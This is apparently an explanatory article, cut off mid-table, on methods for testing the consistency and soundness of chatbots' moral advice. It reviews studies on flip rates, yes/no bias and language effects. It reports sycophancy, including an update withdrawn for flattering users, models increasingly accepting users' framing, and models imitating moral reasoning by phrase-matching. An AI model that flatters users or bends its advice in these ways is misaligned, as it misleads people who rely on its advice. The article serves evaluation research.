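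If experts supply the answers instead, someone has to choose the experts. A panel of Kantians and a panel of utilitarians would rank the same chatbots differently. Singer proposed criteria for a moral expert, including sound logic, knowledge of the main ethical theories and of the relevant facts, and time to think. McGrath replies that undergraduates who paid attention in an introductory course would qualify, and that professors who meet the criteria far better still contradict one another.

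A tester can also look at the reasons behind a verdict, and some now score them with rubrics, as Chiu (2026) does in *MoReBench*. This can help users, who may recognize a good reason even if they couldn't have thought of it. But two people can accurately list the same reasons for and against moving a father into a care home, yet reach opposite conclusions because one gives more weight to his safety and the other to his wish to stay at home. Scoring their lists would not show which of them weighed the reasons correctly.

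Consistency is an attractive measure because testers can check it without an agreed answer. The tester asks the same question in different ways and counts how often the verdict changes. But an adviser can pass this test and still be wrong, for example by always telling people to do whatever benefits them most.

Clear cases would expose that adviser, since it would tell the carer she could take the £50 if she was sure to get away with it. But suppose it also had a rule to recommend whatever benefits the user unless nearly everyone would condemn it. It would then pass the consistency test and the clear cases, and still give selfish advice on every question people disagree about.

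### Moral performance and moral competence

An adviser of that kind gives many right answers for the wrong reasons. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities proposed tests that might detect it. They distinguish moral performance from moral competence, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy. Moral performance means producing morally appropriate answers, while moral competence means producing them on the basis of the considerations that matter morally.

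How a model arrives at good advice may matter even to someone who only wants the advice. Haas and colleagues argue that competence, meaning giving good answers for the right reasons, is probably the best evidence that a model will go on performing well at scale. Fifty good answers about promises are a better guide to the fifty-first if the model gave them because promises matter than if it was matching phrases from an advice column.

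They identify three obstacles to finding out. One is that a model can imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Its training text probably includes the well-known dilemmas and what philosophers have written about them, so a fluent answer about the trolley problem is weak evidence that it understands. They therefore want adversarial tests, which use unfamiliar cases designed so that a model guessing at the expected answer will get it wrong. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a very unusual set of family relationships, for which there is little published commentary to copy.

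The second obstacle is that many considerations can bear on a case at once, and their importance depends on the context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but most people make an exception for a surprise party, while the day of the week is irrelevant. Haas and colleagues propose adding and removing such details in each question. A model fails if it changes its verdict because of the weekday. If it changes its verdict for the party but not for the weekday, and shows the same pattern across many pairs of details, that would help to confirm that it responds to the morally relevant ones.

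Kilov and colleagues found that language models generally did better than laypeople on the usual short scenarios, which make the morally relevant facts obvious. When the researchers buried those facts among irrelevant details, several models did worse. The second test is closer to ordinary use, because people who write to a chatbot about a family quarrel rarely separate the relevant facts from the rest.

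The swapping test still relies on somebody's moral judgment, because the tester has to decide which details are relevant. The day of the week is clearly irrelevant, but it is harder to decide whether it matters that the laptop's buyer is an uncle and not a stranger, since many people think we owe more to family and some utilitarians deny it. The test therefore works best where nearly everyone agrees about relevance, and McGrath's difficulty still applies to other cases.

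The third obstacle is reasonable disagreement between cultures, which Haas and colleagues don't think a clever test can remove. They suggest that developing evaluations for particular cultures may take a global effort. Such evaluations would at least stop testers from treating one country's customs as the standard for everyone. But people within a culture also disagree, and somebody would have to decide whose views represent it.

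May doesn't believe that current AI systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* invites sceptics to put any moral problem to a leading model and predicts that the answer will almost always be more sophisticated and sensible than most people's. That may well be true, and it is compatible with May's view because the prediction is about performance rather than competence. Part of the dispute is also about definitions. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, benchmarks reach different conclusions about what models can do because they define moral competence differently.

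### What happened when a model learned to argue better

If good reasons and consistent verdicts were signs of good judgment, training a model to argue well should also improve its judgment. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet tested this at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), using a small version of Gemma 4, one of Google's language models.

Researchers trained an AI model using 156 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A logic program had confirmed that each dilemma, as formally encoded, contained two duties that a person could fulfil separately but not together, so no compromise could satisfy both. The researchers posed each dilemma five times, telling the model to argue from a different ethical theory each time. The model wrote eight answers to every prompt, then judged them itself by comparing all 28 pairs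 in both orders. Training made the model more likely to write the kind of answer that won these comparisons.

The judge was reasonably good at recognizing arguments that people like. The team tested it on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated. Before training, it reached a stable preference on about two thirds of the pairs, and in 78.5% of those it chose the argument people had rated higher. That rose to 93.3% where people's preference was strongest.

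After training, the model used "must" and "should" more often and "because" and "though" less. The researchers then gave it three tests not used in training. In the first, they reversed the order of the options in 680 ambiguous moral scenarios. The second used 1,391 posts from people seeking everyday advice. In the third, the model had to choose the moral of a fable from five options.

| What the researchers measured | Before training | After training |
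|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Reply to an advice post was indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sided with the narrator, whichever side told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model chose the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model had become more consistent and much more direct, but its judgment had not improved. It still agreed with both sides of a quarrel almost half the time. It also accepted the user's framing slightly more often, in about 30 more posts out of 1,391. If the man with the laptop wrote that his uncle "won't really mind", such a model would be a little more likely to accept this and firmly tell him to sell to the stranger.

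De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model trained to reach verdicts uses the easiest premise available, which is the one the user supplied, but they haven't tested this explanation. The rise in the share of replies that accept the user's framing is fairly secure, because a larger Gemma model scored the same replies and its scores also showed a rise, of 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 7.0). The share itself is less certain, because the larger model classified 54.3% of the original replies as accepting the user's framing, ten times the smaller model's figure.

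The difference between consistency and judgment was even clearer when the team skipped the training and instead put four worked examples in the prompt. With randomly chosen examples, the original model changed its verdict in only 4.3% of the reordered scenarios. But it now accepted the user's framing in 81.4% of posts, and it declared 103 of 587 clear moral cases impossible to resolve, compared with 5 when it had no examples. A tester who measured only the effect of reordering would have concluded that the random examples greatly improved the model.

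Carefully chosen examples did better, reducing changed verdicts to 2.1% and the rate at which the model sided with both narrators to 26.8%. But the model still accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts and judged 32 of the clear cases impossible to resolve.

The experiment used a model far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, and the team trained each version only once. Picking the moral of a fable is also partly a test of reading, so the three-point fall on that task is weak evidence of worse moral judgment. However, two variants, one trained on invented dilemmas and the other with its intermediate reasoning included in the training, showed the same split between consistency and judgment. The experiment shows that a model can become more consistent without becoming better at moral judgment, but it doesn't show how often this happens in larger models.

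### A narrower standard for an aid

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), by Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu, proposes a more modest role for AI than the one discussed so far, in which the user adopts the chatbot's verdict as his own. Users would tell the software their moral principles and values, and it would gather the relevant facts and work out which option fitted them best. The software would resemble the "ideal observer" that philosophers sometimes imagine, a judge with full information and no bias, except that it would start from the user's values. Giubilini and Savulescu thought it could help because people often lack the time and information to apply their own principles well.

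Software that bases its moral advice on the user's own values is easier to judge, because nobody has to settle the dispute between Singer and Korsgaard first. Suppose a woman wants to give £500 to charity, cares most about animal suffering and refuses to support any group that breaks the law. A tester can check whether the recommended charities exist, whether the software describes their work accurately and whether any of them has a criminal record. The woman can judge whether the recommendation fits the priorities she gave.

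The narrower standard also changes what counts as a fault. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge that their advice test treats any acceptance of the user's framing as a failure, which is only partly right for an aid. If the man with the laptop says that family comes first, the software should work from that value. But it should suggest that he ask his uncle if he says that his uncle won't mind, because that is a claim about his uncle.

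A drawback of the narrow standard is that the perfectly consistent selfish adviser would meet it if the user cared only about himself. People also describe their values vaguely, or more nobly than they live by them, so an aid may have to interpret what they say and could get it wrong.

The hardest cases arise when the user's own values conflict. A woman may want her father to be safe but also want to respect his wish to stay at home. She can use a chatbot as an aid to find out what each choice would involve. If she then asks which value should take priority and accepts the answer because the chatbot gave it, she is treating it as an authority, and she is no better able to check its credentials than before.

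## Testing whether the same question gets the same answer

A user can check a chatbot's consistency by sending the same question several times, rewording it, telling it as a story about somebody else, or asking "Must I keep my promise?" instead of "May I take the better offer?" The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict reverses after a change that shouldn't matter.

If a tester rewords 200 questions and the chatbot reverses its verdict on 14, the flip rate is 7%. But some of those verdicts might have changed without the rewording, because the model samples its text at random. So the tester first has to measure the noise floor, which is how often the verdict changes when the identical question is repeated.

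### Repeating the identical question

Some models change their answer to the same question much more often than others. Two people who each sent GPT-4o the trolley question that Pfeffer and colleagues used in 2024 would have had a 25% chance of getting opposite verdicts. With o1-mini, which never answered "no", the chance was practically zero.

Everyday questions seem to produce less noise. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 posts from early 2025 on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. Each model judged each post three times, choosing among five verdicts: the narrator was at fault, the other party was, everyone was, no one was, or the post didn't give enough information. The noise floor, the share of posts on which a model's three verdicts weren't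 identical, was about 4% for GPT-4.1 and 13% for DeepSeek V3.

Ratings need a different measure, because a change from "very wrong" to "extremely wrong" is hardly a reversal. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of healthcare decisions, put each question to 19 model configurations ten times. It reports how often a model gave its own most common rating, and the median ranged from 63% to 84%, depending on the question. That is far above chance, but this measure doesn't distinguish a model that alternates between neighbouring ratings from one that jumps across the scale.

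The intraclass correlation does. It compares how much the ratings differ between cases with how much they differ between repeats of the same case:

ICC = variance between cases / (variance between cases + variance between repeats)

A correlation of 1 means that every repeat of a case got the same rating, and a correlation near 0 means that almost all the variation in ratings comes from differences between repeats, not between cases. If the variance between cases is 1.0 and the variance between repeats is 0.3, the correlation is 1.0 / 1.3, or 0.77.

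Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (2026), measured it for six models. They gave each model 90 short descriptions of wrongdoing, asked it to rate them from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong", and did this five times within five hours. The correlations were:

| Model | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 |
| Claude | 0.76 |
| Grok 3 | 0.76 |
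| DeepSeek V3 | 0.73 |
| Mistral | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.51 |

The figures were much lower for some topics. For acts of disloyalty, they ranged from 0.57 down to 0.05 for Gemini. This may exaggerate the instability. The models rated disloyalty as less wrong than anything else, and if they gave most of those cases similar ratings, even a little noise would lower the correlation substantially. In the example above, cutting the variance between cases from 1.0 to 0.1 would lower the correlation from 0.77 to 0.25, even though the amount of noise stayed the same.

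Oliver and colleagues also shuffled the 90 cases before each round and entered them one after another in a chat. A model that rated a theft straight after a murder in one round might have rated it after a white lie in the next, so the rounds were not exact repetitions. Some of the variation may come from the order of the cases within a conversation, which is a separate problem.

Five hours is also too short to show whether a model will give the same ratings next month. The provider may not have changed anything that afternoon, and in Himmelreich's study, GPT-4o gave steady answers within each session but different ones nine days apart. Even within the five hours, the version of the correlation that Oliver and colleagues used doesn't detect a uniform shift in ratings. If a model had rated every case one point more harshly in the last round, the correlation would have stayed the same.

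### Changing only the wording

Once the tester knows the noise floor, they can change details that have no moral importance. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, edit the Reddit posts by removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail such as the weather, or adding an irrelevant sentence. Two reviewers checked 100 of the study's altered posts and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict.

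After these surface edits, 7.5% of verdicts flipped. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out that this is within the noise floor of 4–13%, so the edits appear to change verdicts little more than asking the same question again would.

This is largely right, but the comparison makes the models look a little steadier than they were, because the two figures count different things. A post counted towards the noise floor if any of the three original verdicts differed. A flip meant that one new verdict differed from the majority of those three, which happens less often by chance. If a model gives its less common verdict one time in ten, three repeats will disagree 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³), but a fourth answer will differ from the majority only about 12% of the time. For any such split between two verdicts, chance alone should produce a flip rate between a third and two thirds of the noise floor.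 The middle column below shows that range for each model.

| Model | Noise floor | Flips expected from noise alone | Flips after surface edits | Flips after viewpoint changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 2.8–5.5% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

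Noise could therefore explain all of DeepSeek's flips, but at most about a third of GPT-4.1's. Across the four models, it probably accounts for around half of the 7.5%, and the edits changed perhaps 2% to 5% of verdicts.

Newer models may do at least as well. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios. Each model gave both versions the same verdict in nine or ten pairs. Ten pairs are too few to estimate the flip rate precisely, since even a perfect score is compatible with a rate of up to 26%.

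Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had the models judge 200 of the posts 15 times each. Edits were most likely to change a model's verdict on the posts where its repeated verdicts disagreed. They estimated that a post with widely varying verdicts was about twice as likely to flip as one with nearly unanimous verdicts. Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one also flipped far more often than verdicts that blamed the other party.

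An ordinary user can easily run this check. If a man sends his question five times in separate chats and gets three answers favoring his uncle and two favoring a stranger, the model's answer is not stable, and a small change in his wording could change it. He would learn less from five identical answers, because the model could still give a different one if he told the same story differently.

### Changing the narrator's viewpoint

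Van Nuenen and Sachdeva next had the posts rewritten in two ways. One version kept the first person but removed the forum's slang and ended with "Am I at fault?" The other told the story in the third person and called the narrator "the main person". Together these changes flipped 24.3% of verdicts, about three times as many as the surface edits did and too many for noise to explain.

The label "viewpoint" is slightly misleading. The third-person version flipped 27.3% of verdicts, but the first-person version, which kept the narrator's viewpoint, still flipped 21.3%. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from removing the forum's style and replacing its way of asking for a verdict. Changing "I" to "the main person" may have added only about six percentage points.

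A model might also have a good reason to change its verdict when the viewpoint changes. People tend to describe their own quarrels in a flattering way, so a sensible listener might trust a first-person account less than one that looks neutral. But this caution should mostly move blame between the narrator and the other party. The rewritten posts instead led the models to blame either individual alone less often and to choose "everyone" or "no one" more often, so neither sensible caution nor a bias towards the narrator can fully explain the changes.

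In this experiment, there was no reason to treat the third-person version as more neutral, since it contained the same selection of facts. A user who rewrites his own account in the third person adds no independent evidence. The proper response to a one-sided story is to ask for the other side, whether the story is told in the first or third person.

Some additions are harder to classify. One man posted that his girlfriend, who gets anxious after drinking caffeine, had asked him for a cup of Earl Grey. He questioned her choice, and she felt judged. Three of the four models said that no one was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. The events were the same, but his confidence might be evidence of how he had treated her, so the change isn't necessarily an error. Across six such additions, including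 "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing", 10.8% of verdicts flipped.

How serious a flip is depends on which categories the verdict moves between. If it changes from "the narrator was at fault" to "everyone was at fault", the narrator is still at fault. Across all the edits, 58% of flips changed whether the narrator was to blame at all. The share was 28% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Qwen, so two models with similar flip rates could give users different amounts of contradictory advice.

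### Changing the answer format

A tester can also keep the story the same and change how the model has to answer. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers. They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgments did not hold up, because the presentation of the options had distorted the models' answers.

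Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found large effects as well. They took 100 unedited posts and changed only the instructions:

- Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts.
- Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, where a provider or developer usually puts its own, changed 22.5%. The figure was 39% for GPT-4.1 and 11% for Claude.
- Sending the post with no instructions at all changed 55%.

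They describe such choices as the largest source of instability in their study. That is hard to establish from these figures, because they chose the 100 posts to include equal numbers of four verdicts. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were the most stable. The smaller set therefore had a larger share of less stable verdicts, so its flip rates can't be compared directly with the 7.5% and 24.3%.

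The third result matters most to people who use chatbots, since hardly anyone sends a list of permitted verdicts with a question. Without instructions, the models mostly offered support and practical suggestions, and they blamed the narrator in 9% of replies, compared with 38% when they had to choose a verdict. Part of the 55% comes from the difficulty of sorting such replies into categories. A model did the sorting, and two people who sorted a sample agreed on the exact category only 66% of the time, although they agreed 89% of the time on whether the reply blamed the narrator. But the fall from 38% to 9% is too large to be only a sorting problem, so a benchmark that forces a verdict can make a chatbot look much more willing to criticise its users than it is in conversation.

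Reversing a yes-or-no question can reveal contradictions in a model's advice. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. Models often answered "no" both when asked whether to leave the call to help and when asked whether to stay on it rather than help.

The example comes from a 2025 paper by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, who tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In one experiment, they used everyday dilemmas from Reddit and asked about each act in both directions. People's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the two forms, while the models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points. The experiment included 491 people, according to the abstract of an earlier version, *Large language models amplify human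 biases in moral decision-making* (2024).

A bias towards "no" could lead the chatbot to give the man with the laptop incompatible advice. It might answer "no" both when he asks "May I sell to the stranger?" and when he asks "Must I keep my promise to my uncle?" Neither reply would look strange on its own, and he would probably ask only one of the questions.

The four models also preferred inaction more strongly than people did. This omission bias could be consistent, because a model might hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it. It becomes suspicious when a model's choice depends on which option happens to count as doing nothing. In questions about helping others, the models chose the helpful option about half the time when it required action, but 99% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. People chose it about half the time either way.

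The biases probably arose when companies trained the models to behave like chatbots. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained for chatbot use showed both biases, but the version without that training and one trained on data from psychology experiments did not. Maier concluded that asking people whether they like a model's replies, a common way to train chatbots, is not enough to detect such biases. A person who rates one reply at a time doesn't see the question that would have produced the opposite answer.

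### Separating bias from judgment

If a model says "no" to both questions, a tester still wants to know which way it leans and how strongly the format affects its answer. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) measured the two separately for ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The study used 1.35 million calls and 20 well-known dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted dying and sacrificing one person to save several.

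The method starts with a pair of questions, such as "Do you approve of this?" and "Do you oppose this?" Let p₊ be the probability that the model supports the act when it has to say "yes" to do so, and p₋ the probability that it supports the same act when it has to say "no". Then:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 (the model's stance)

b = p₊ − p₋ (the bias of the format)

Suppose a model supports the act 90% of the time in the first form and 40% in the second. Its stance is z = 0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.3, a mild lean in favour on a scale from −1 to 1. Its bias is b = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, half the maximum bias towards "yes". A tester who asked only the first question would think the model strongly favoured the act, and one who asked only the second would think it leaned slightly against.

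Two extreme cases show why the formulas work. A model that supports the act in both forms of the question every time has z = 1 and b = 0. A model that always says "yes", whatever the question, has z = 0 and b = 1, so it is correctly scored as having no stance.

But b doesn't show what is pulling the model. In a question that ends "Answer yes or no", the word "yes" also comes first, so a pull towards the word looks the same as a pull towards the first option. Huang separated them by also printing "no" before "yes". If *d₁* is the bias with "yes" first and *d₂* the bias with "no" first, then:

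pull of the word = (d₁ + d₂) / 2

pull of the position = (d₁ − d₂) / 2

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, had the largest bias in the usual order, −0.91. Reversing the order reduced the bias to about −0.49. The model therefore favoured the word "no", which accounted for −0.70 of the original bias, and whichever option came last, which accounted for the other −0.21.

A third bias is harder to detect because answering "yes" means both choosing a word and affirming what the question proposes. A model might tend to affirm but avoid the word "yes". If the first tendency shifts its answer by +0.4 and the second by −0.4, they cancel out in every yes-or-no question, and reversing the question or the order of the options won't reveal them. To separate these tendencies, Huang replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B and varied which label meant approval.

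With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6-Luna would have passed a simple audit using ordinary flipped questions, since its bias on them was −0.08, which could easily be zero. With neutral labels, however, it had a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.58), the largest of any model tested. A ranking based on the flipped questions alone would have put Luna among the best models and Sonnet 4.5 last, even though Sonnet 4.5 had almost no pull towards affirming or denying as such. Users could have avoided most of Sonnet 4.5's bias by not asking yes-or-no questions.

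A low average can also reflect the choice of dilemmas. When a model has a firm view, it gives the same verdict in both forms and shows almost no bias, but when it is nearly undecided, a small pull is enough to change the answer. Huang describes this with a standard S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ):

p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

Here θ is the model's stance, which he measured separately by asking for ratings; *m* is its susceptibility to the format; and *s* is how gradually its answers change as its stance changes. A model with *m* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.2 that is undecided (θ = 0) supports the act 73% of the time in one form and 27% in the other, so b = 0.46. If the same model strongly favours the act (θ = 0.8), the figures are 99% and 95%, and b falls to 0.04. A tester who used only clear cases would find almost no bias in this model, even though it is quite unreliable on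 questions people find difficult.

Longer reasoning reduced some biases, but others remained. It reduced Sonnet 4.5's overall bias by 0.70, but Luna still had a bias of +0.22 towards affirming at the highest setting tested. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva likewise found that four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed.

Huang addresses this by letting the model answer in its own words and having a second model record which option it chose. The models chose a single option in 97.5% of about 23,000 replies, and two recording models from different companies never recorded opposite choices for the same reply. The results also agreed well with the stances he had measured through ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87.

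This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 55% of verdicts that changed when van Nuenen and Sachdeva removed their instructions, because the two teams asked for different things. Huang described two options and asked for a decision, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva sent only the post and then sorted the reply into five categories. A tester can therefore drop the answer codes without much loss, but should still ask for a decision. That better measures the model's judgment, though not necessarily what it tells a user who never asks it to decide.

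These results all come from a small set of dilemmas, 18 for the main figures, so a million calls about them can't show how a model would behave on others. The dilemmas are also old enough that the models had probably seen them in training.

### Applying one principle to several cases

Each test so far has used a single case. An adviser should also treat different cases alike when the same principle settles them. If the chatbot tells the man to keep his promise about the laptop, it should normally tell a woman to keep a similar promise about a bicycle.

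Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tried to test this kind of coherence. They wrote four scenarios and, for each scenario, three prompts in the style of each of three moral theories: utilitarianism, deontology (which judges acts by duties and rules) and virtue ethics (which judges them by what a person of good character would do). They put the 36 prompts to three small open models, translated the replies into formal logic, and looked for contradictions between replies for the same scenario and theory.

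Over the whole study, 19 of 108 pairs (18%) conflicted. The rate was 25% for the prompts about duty, 19% for the utilitarian ones and 8% for those about virtue. The highest reported rate, 78%, is for one scenario under one theory, where seven of nine pairs conflicted.

Even 18% may be too high, because the prompts were not equivalent. In the scenario with the 78% rate, a woman with dementia wakes each morning and asks for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the shop. One prompt includes the objection that this violates the duty to tell the truth. Another includes the objection that telling her the truth would put a rigid rule above the duty to protect her. Both end with "Is this morally correct?", but the question is about lying in the first prompt and telling the truth in the second, so a consistent adviser should give opposite answers.

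The method also seems to have counted differences that were not contradictions. In response to these prompts, Llama wrote in one reply that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and in another that it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother. Nokhiz and colleagues treated the two replies as inconsistent, but most people could accept both. The study is therefore weak evidence that models contradict themselves. It also tested models far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots.

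A cleaner test changes a fact that the principle plainly treats as irrelevant. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* tested ten scenarios, each in three versions that differed only in the demographic details of the people involved. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts in three of the ten scenarios and GPT-5.5 in two. With reasoning, each model was inconsistent in one. These numbers are too small to show that reasoning helped, but any clear inconsistency of this kind is a fault, because few moral theories would let the verdict on an act depend on demographic details.

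### Asking in another language

A well-translated question is also the same question. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, give the example of wealthy parents who won't support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English and supported them in Chinese.

Li and colleagues varied the language of the story and the language of the model's written reasoning separately. Nine models judged 847 dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 from a Chinese collection in all four combinations of English and Chinese. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the reasoning language moved the share of harsh verdicts by an average of 7.2 percentage points, and changing the story's language moved it by 3.5. The results for the Chinese dilemmas were nearly the same. Most models were more lenient in Chinese.

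On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the reasoning language flipped roughly as many verdicts as changing the story's language for every model, rather than twice as many. The flips caused by the story's language must have gone in both directions more often, so they partly cancelled out in the average. That cancellation doesn't help a user who received the wrong advice.

The highest flip rates ranged from 16% for GLM-4.6 to 37% for Ernie-4.5. Li and colleagues ran each combination only once, so there is no noise floor to compare these figures with. They did use a temperature of zero, which makes the model choose its most probable text and so should remove most of the randomness. The instructions could also have affected the answers, because telling a model it is "a native Chinese speaker" may lead it to imitate one as well as change languages. When the researchers told models to write in Chinese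 but apply English moral standards, the effect shrank but did not disappear.

Switching languages seems to have made the models' verdicts more or less severe without changing which moral considerations affected them most. Li and colleagues estimated how strongly each consideration, such as harm or loyalty, affected a model's verdicts, and found that the ranking stayed much the same across languages, with an average correlation of 0.88. They think a shift in severity may be easier to correct than a change in the ranking. They also note that bilingual people tend to judge some dilemmas more leniently in a foreign language, so the models may have learned this tendency from people.

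### How consistent people are

It would be unfair to expect a chatbot never to change its answers if human advisers often change theirs. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people to judge dilemmas in which saving some lives means sacrificing others, then asked them again six to eight days later. According to the blog post *how stable are moral judgments* (2022), the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. On average, 49% of ratings changed at least slightly, and in 14% of cases people no longer held their original judgment. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren later found similar stability for two other kinds of moral question.

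The difference between the human 0.66 and GPT-4's 0.77 doesn't show that the model was steadier. The people had a week between the two tests and the model had at most five hours, and the cases were different, which affects a correlation directly. A person who answers the same question twice in one afternoon can also remember the first answer and repeat it, while a model in a new chat normally can't. The human figures show that an adviser can be worth consulting without being perfectly stable, but they don't establish how stable a chatbot needs to be.

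Training in ethics doesn't seem to stop the presentation of a case from affecting people's moral judgments. Some philosophers had defended their reliance on intuitions about imaginary cases by arguing that experts would not show the unstable judgments psychologists found in laypeople. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this the "expertise defense". Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested it in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* and found that the order of the scenarios affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected two comparison groups. The order also influenced which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards.

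In a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether the philosophers had answered too quickly. They made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case. This did not reduce the effects of order or framing, and the philosophers were again no less affected than other academics.

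The size of such effects in any one person is less certain. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, point out that most experiments give each wording to a different group. If 20 people in a hundred would switch from "yes" to "no" when the wording changed, and another 20 from "no" to "yes", the two groups would give the same average answer, and the experiment would find no effect even though 40 people were inconsistent. Averages such as the 4.6-point difference in Cheung's study may hide such flips. A model can answer both versions in separate chats without remembering the first, so its flip rate is easier to measure than a person's.

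The models Cheung tested were clearly less consistent than people on the yes-or-no questions, but on simple repetition the evidence so far doesn't favour either side. Human inconsistency also does less damage in one respect, because different friends have different weaknesses. If the man asks three friends about the laptop, their errors may partly cancel out, but if he asks one chatbot three times in the same words, a bias towards "no" will affect all three replies. He would do better to ask a second model. The four models van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested agreed with each other on only 71% of posts on average, so a second opinion would often reveal a disagreement that repeating the question would miss.

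## Testing whether advice bends to the user and the conversation

The tests so far put one question to a model in a fresh chat, but the man with the laptop would probably keep talking. After the chatbot tells him to keep his promise, he might write that his uncle has just bought another laptop, that he would rather take the £300, or that the weather is lovely. The news about the uncle is a good reason to change the advice, the man's preference is a much weaker reason, and the weather is irrelevant. A single-question test can't distinguish a chatbot that changes its advice only for the uncle's news from one that changes it for all three remarks.

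Changing advice to please the user is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The problem became widely known in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after people complained that it was sycophantic. But a chatbot that never changed its advice would get a perfect score on a test for sycophancy alone, so a fair test must also include facts that should change the advice.

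### Sixty versions of each dilemma

*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) tested for both failures. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, took 200 dilemmas from Chiu's MoReBench, half of them everyday problems and half problems that an AI agent might face. Each came with a proposed action, a reason for it and a reason against it. In one dilemma, a user with a small budget needs supplies for a charity event, but the cheap goods in the shop come from sweatshops.

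A script supplied the user's side of the conversation. The user described the situation, gave both reasons and finally asked, "So what do I do?" The researchers varied four things:

- the order of the two reasons (two versions);
- whether the reasons came in one message or in separate messages (two versions);
- whether the user favoured the action, opposed it or stated no view (three versions);
- whether the user added nothing, a relevant new fact or an irrelevant remark, with the fact and the remark each also appearing in capital letters to suggest emotion (five versions).

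This gives 60 versions of each dilemma, or 12,000 conversations per model. The four models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, so there were 48,000 conversations in all.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the new facts, which were meant to count against whatever the tested model had just advised. Most were deadlines or physical obstacles. In the charity case, the user learned that the main donor was boycotting the shop's brand. The irrelevant remarks were cheerful comments about subjects such as the weather.

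The dilemmas had no agreed answers, so the researchers measured how far the advice moved between versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro also served as the model grader, a language model that scores another model's answers. It scored each reply from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"), in steps of 0.25. Two people checked a sample of 50 replies for each model. The grader's scores matched theirs exactly 86% of the time, while the two people matched each other 94% of the time. That is good agreement on a nine-point scale. One concern is that the same model wrote the new facts, graded the replies and was one of the models tested. However, its scores evidently weren't biased much towards its own family, since the Gemini models did poorly on several of the tests.

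### What moved the advice

| Change to the conversation | Effect on the final advice |
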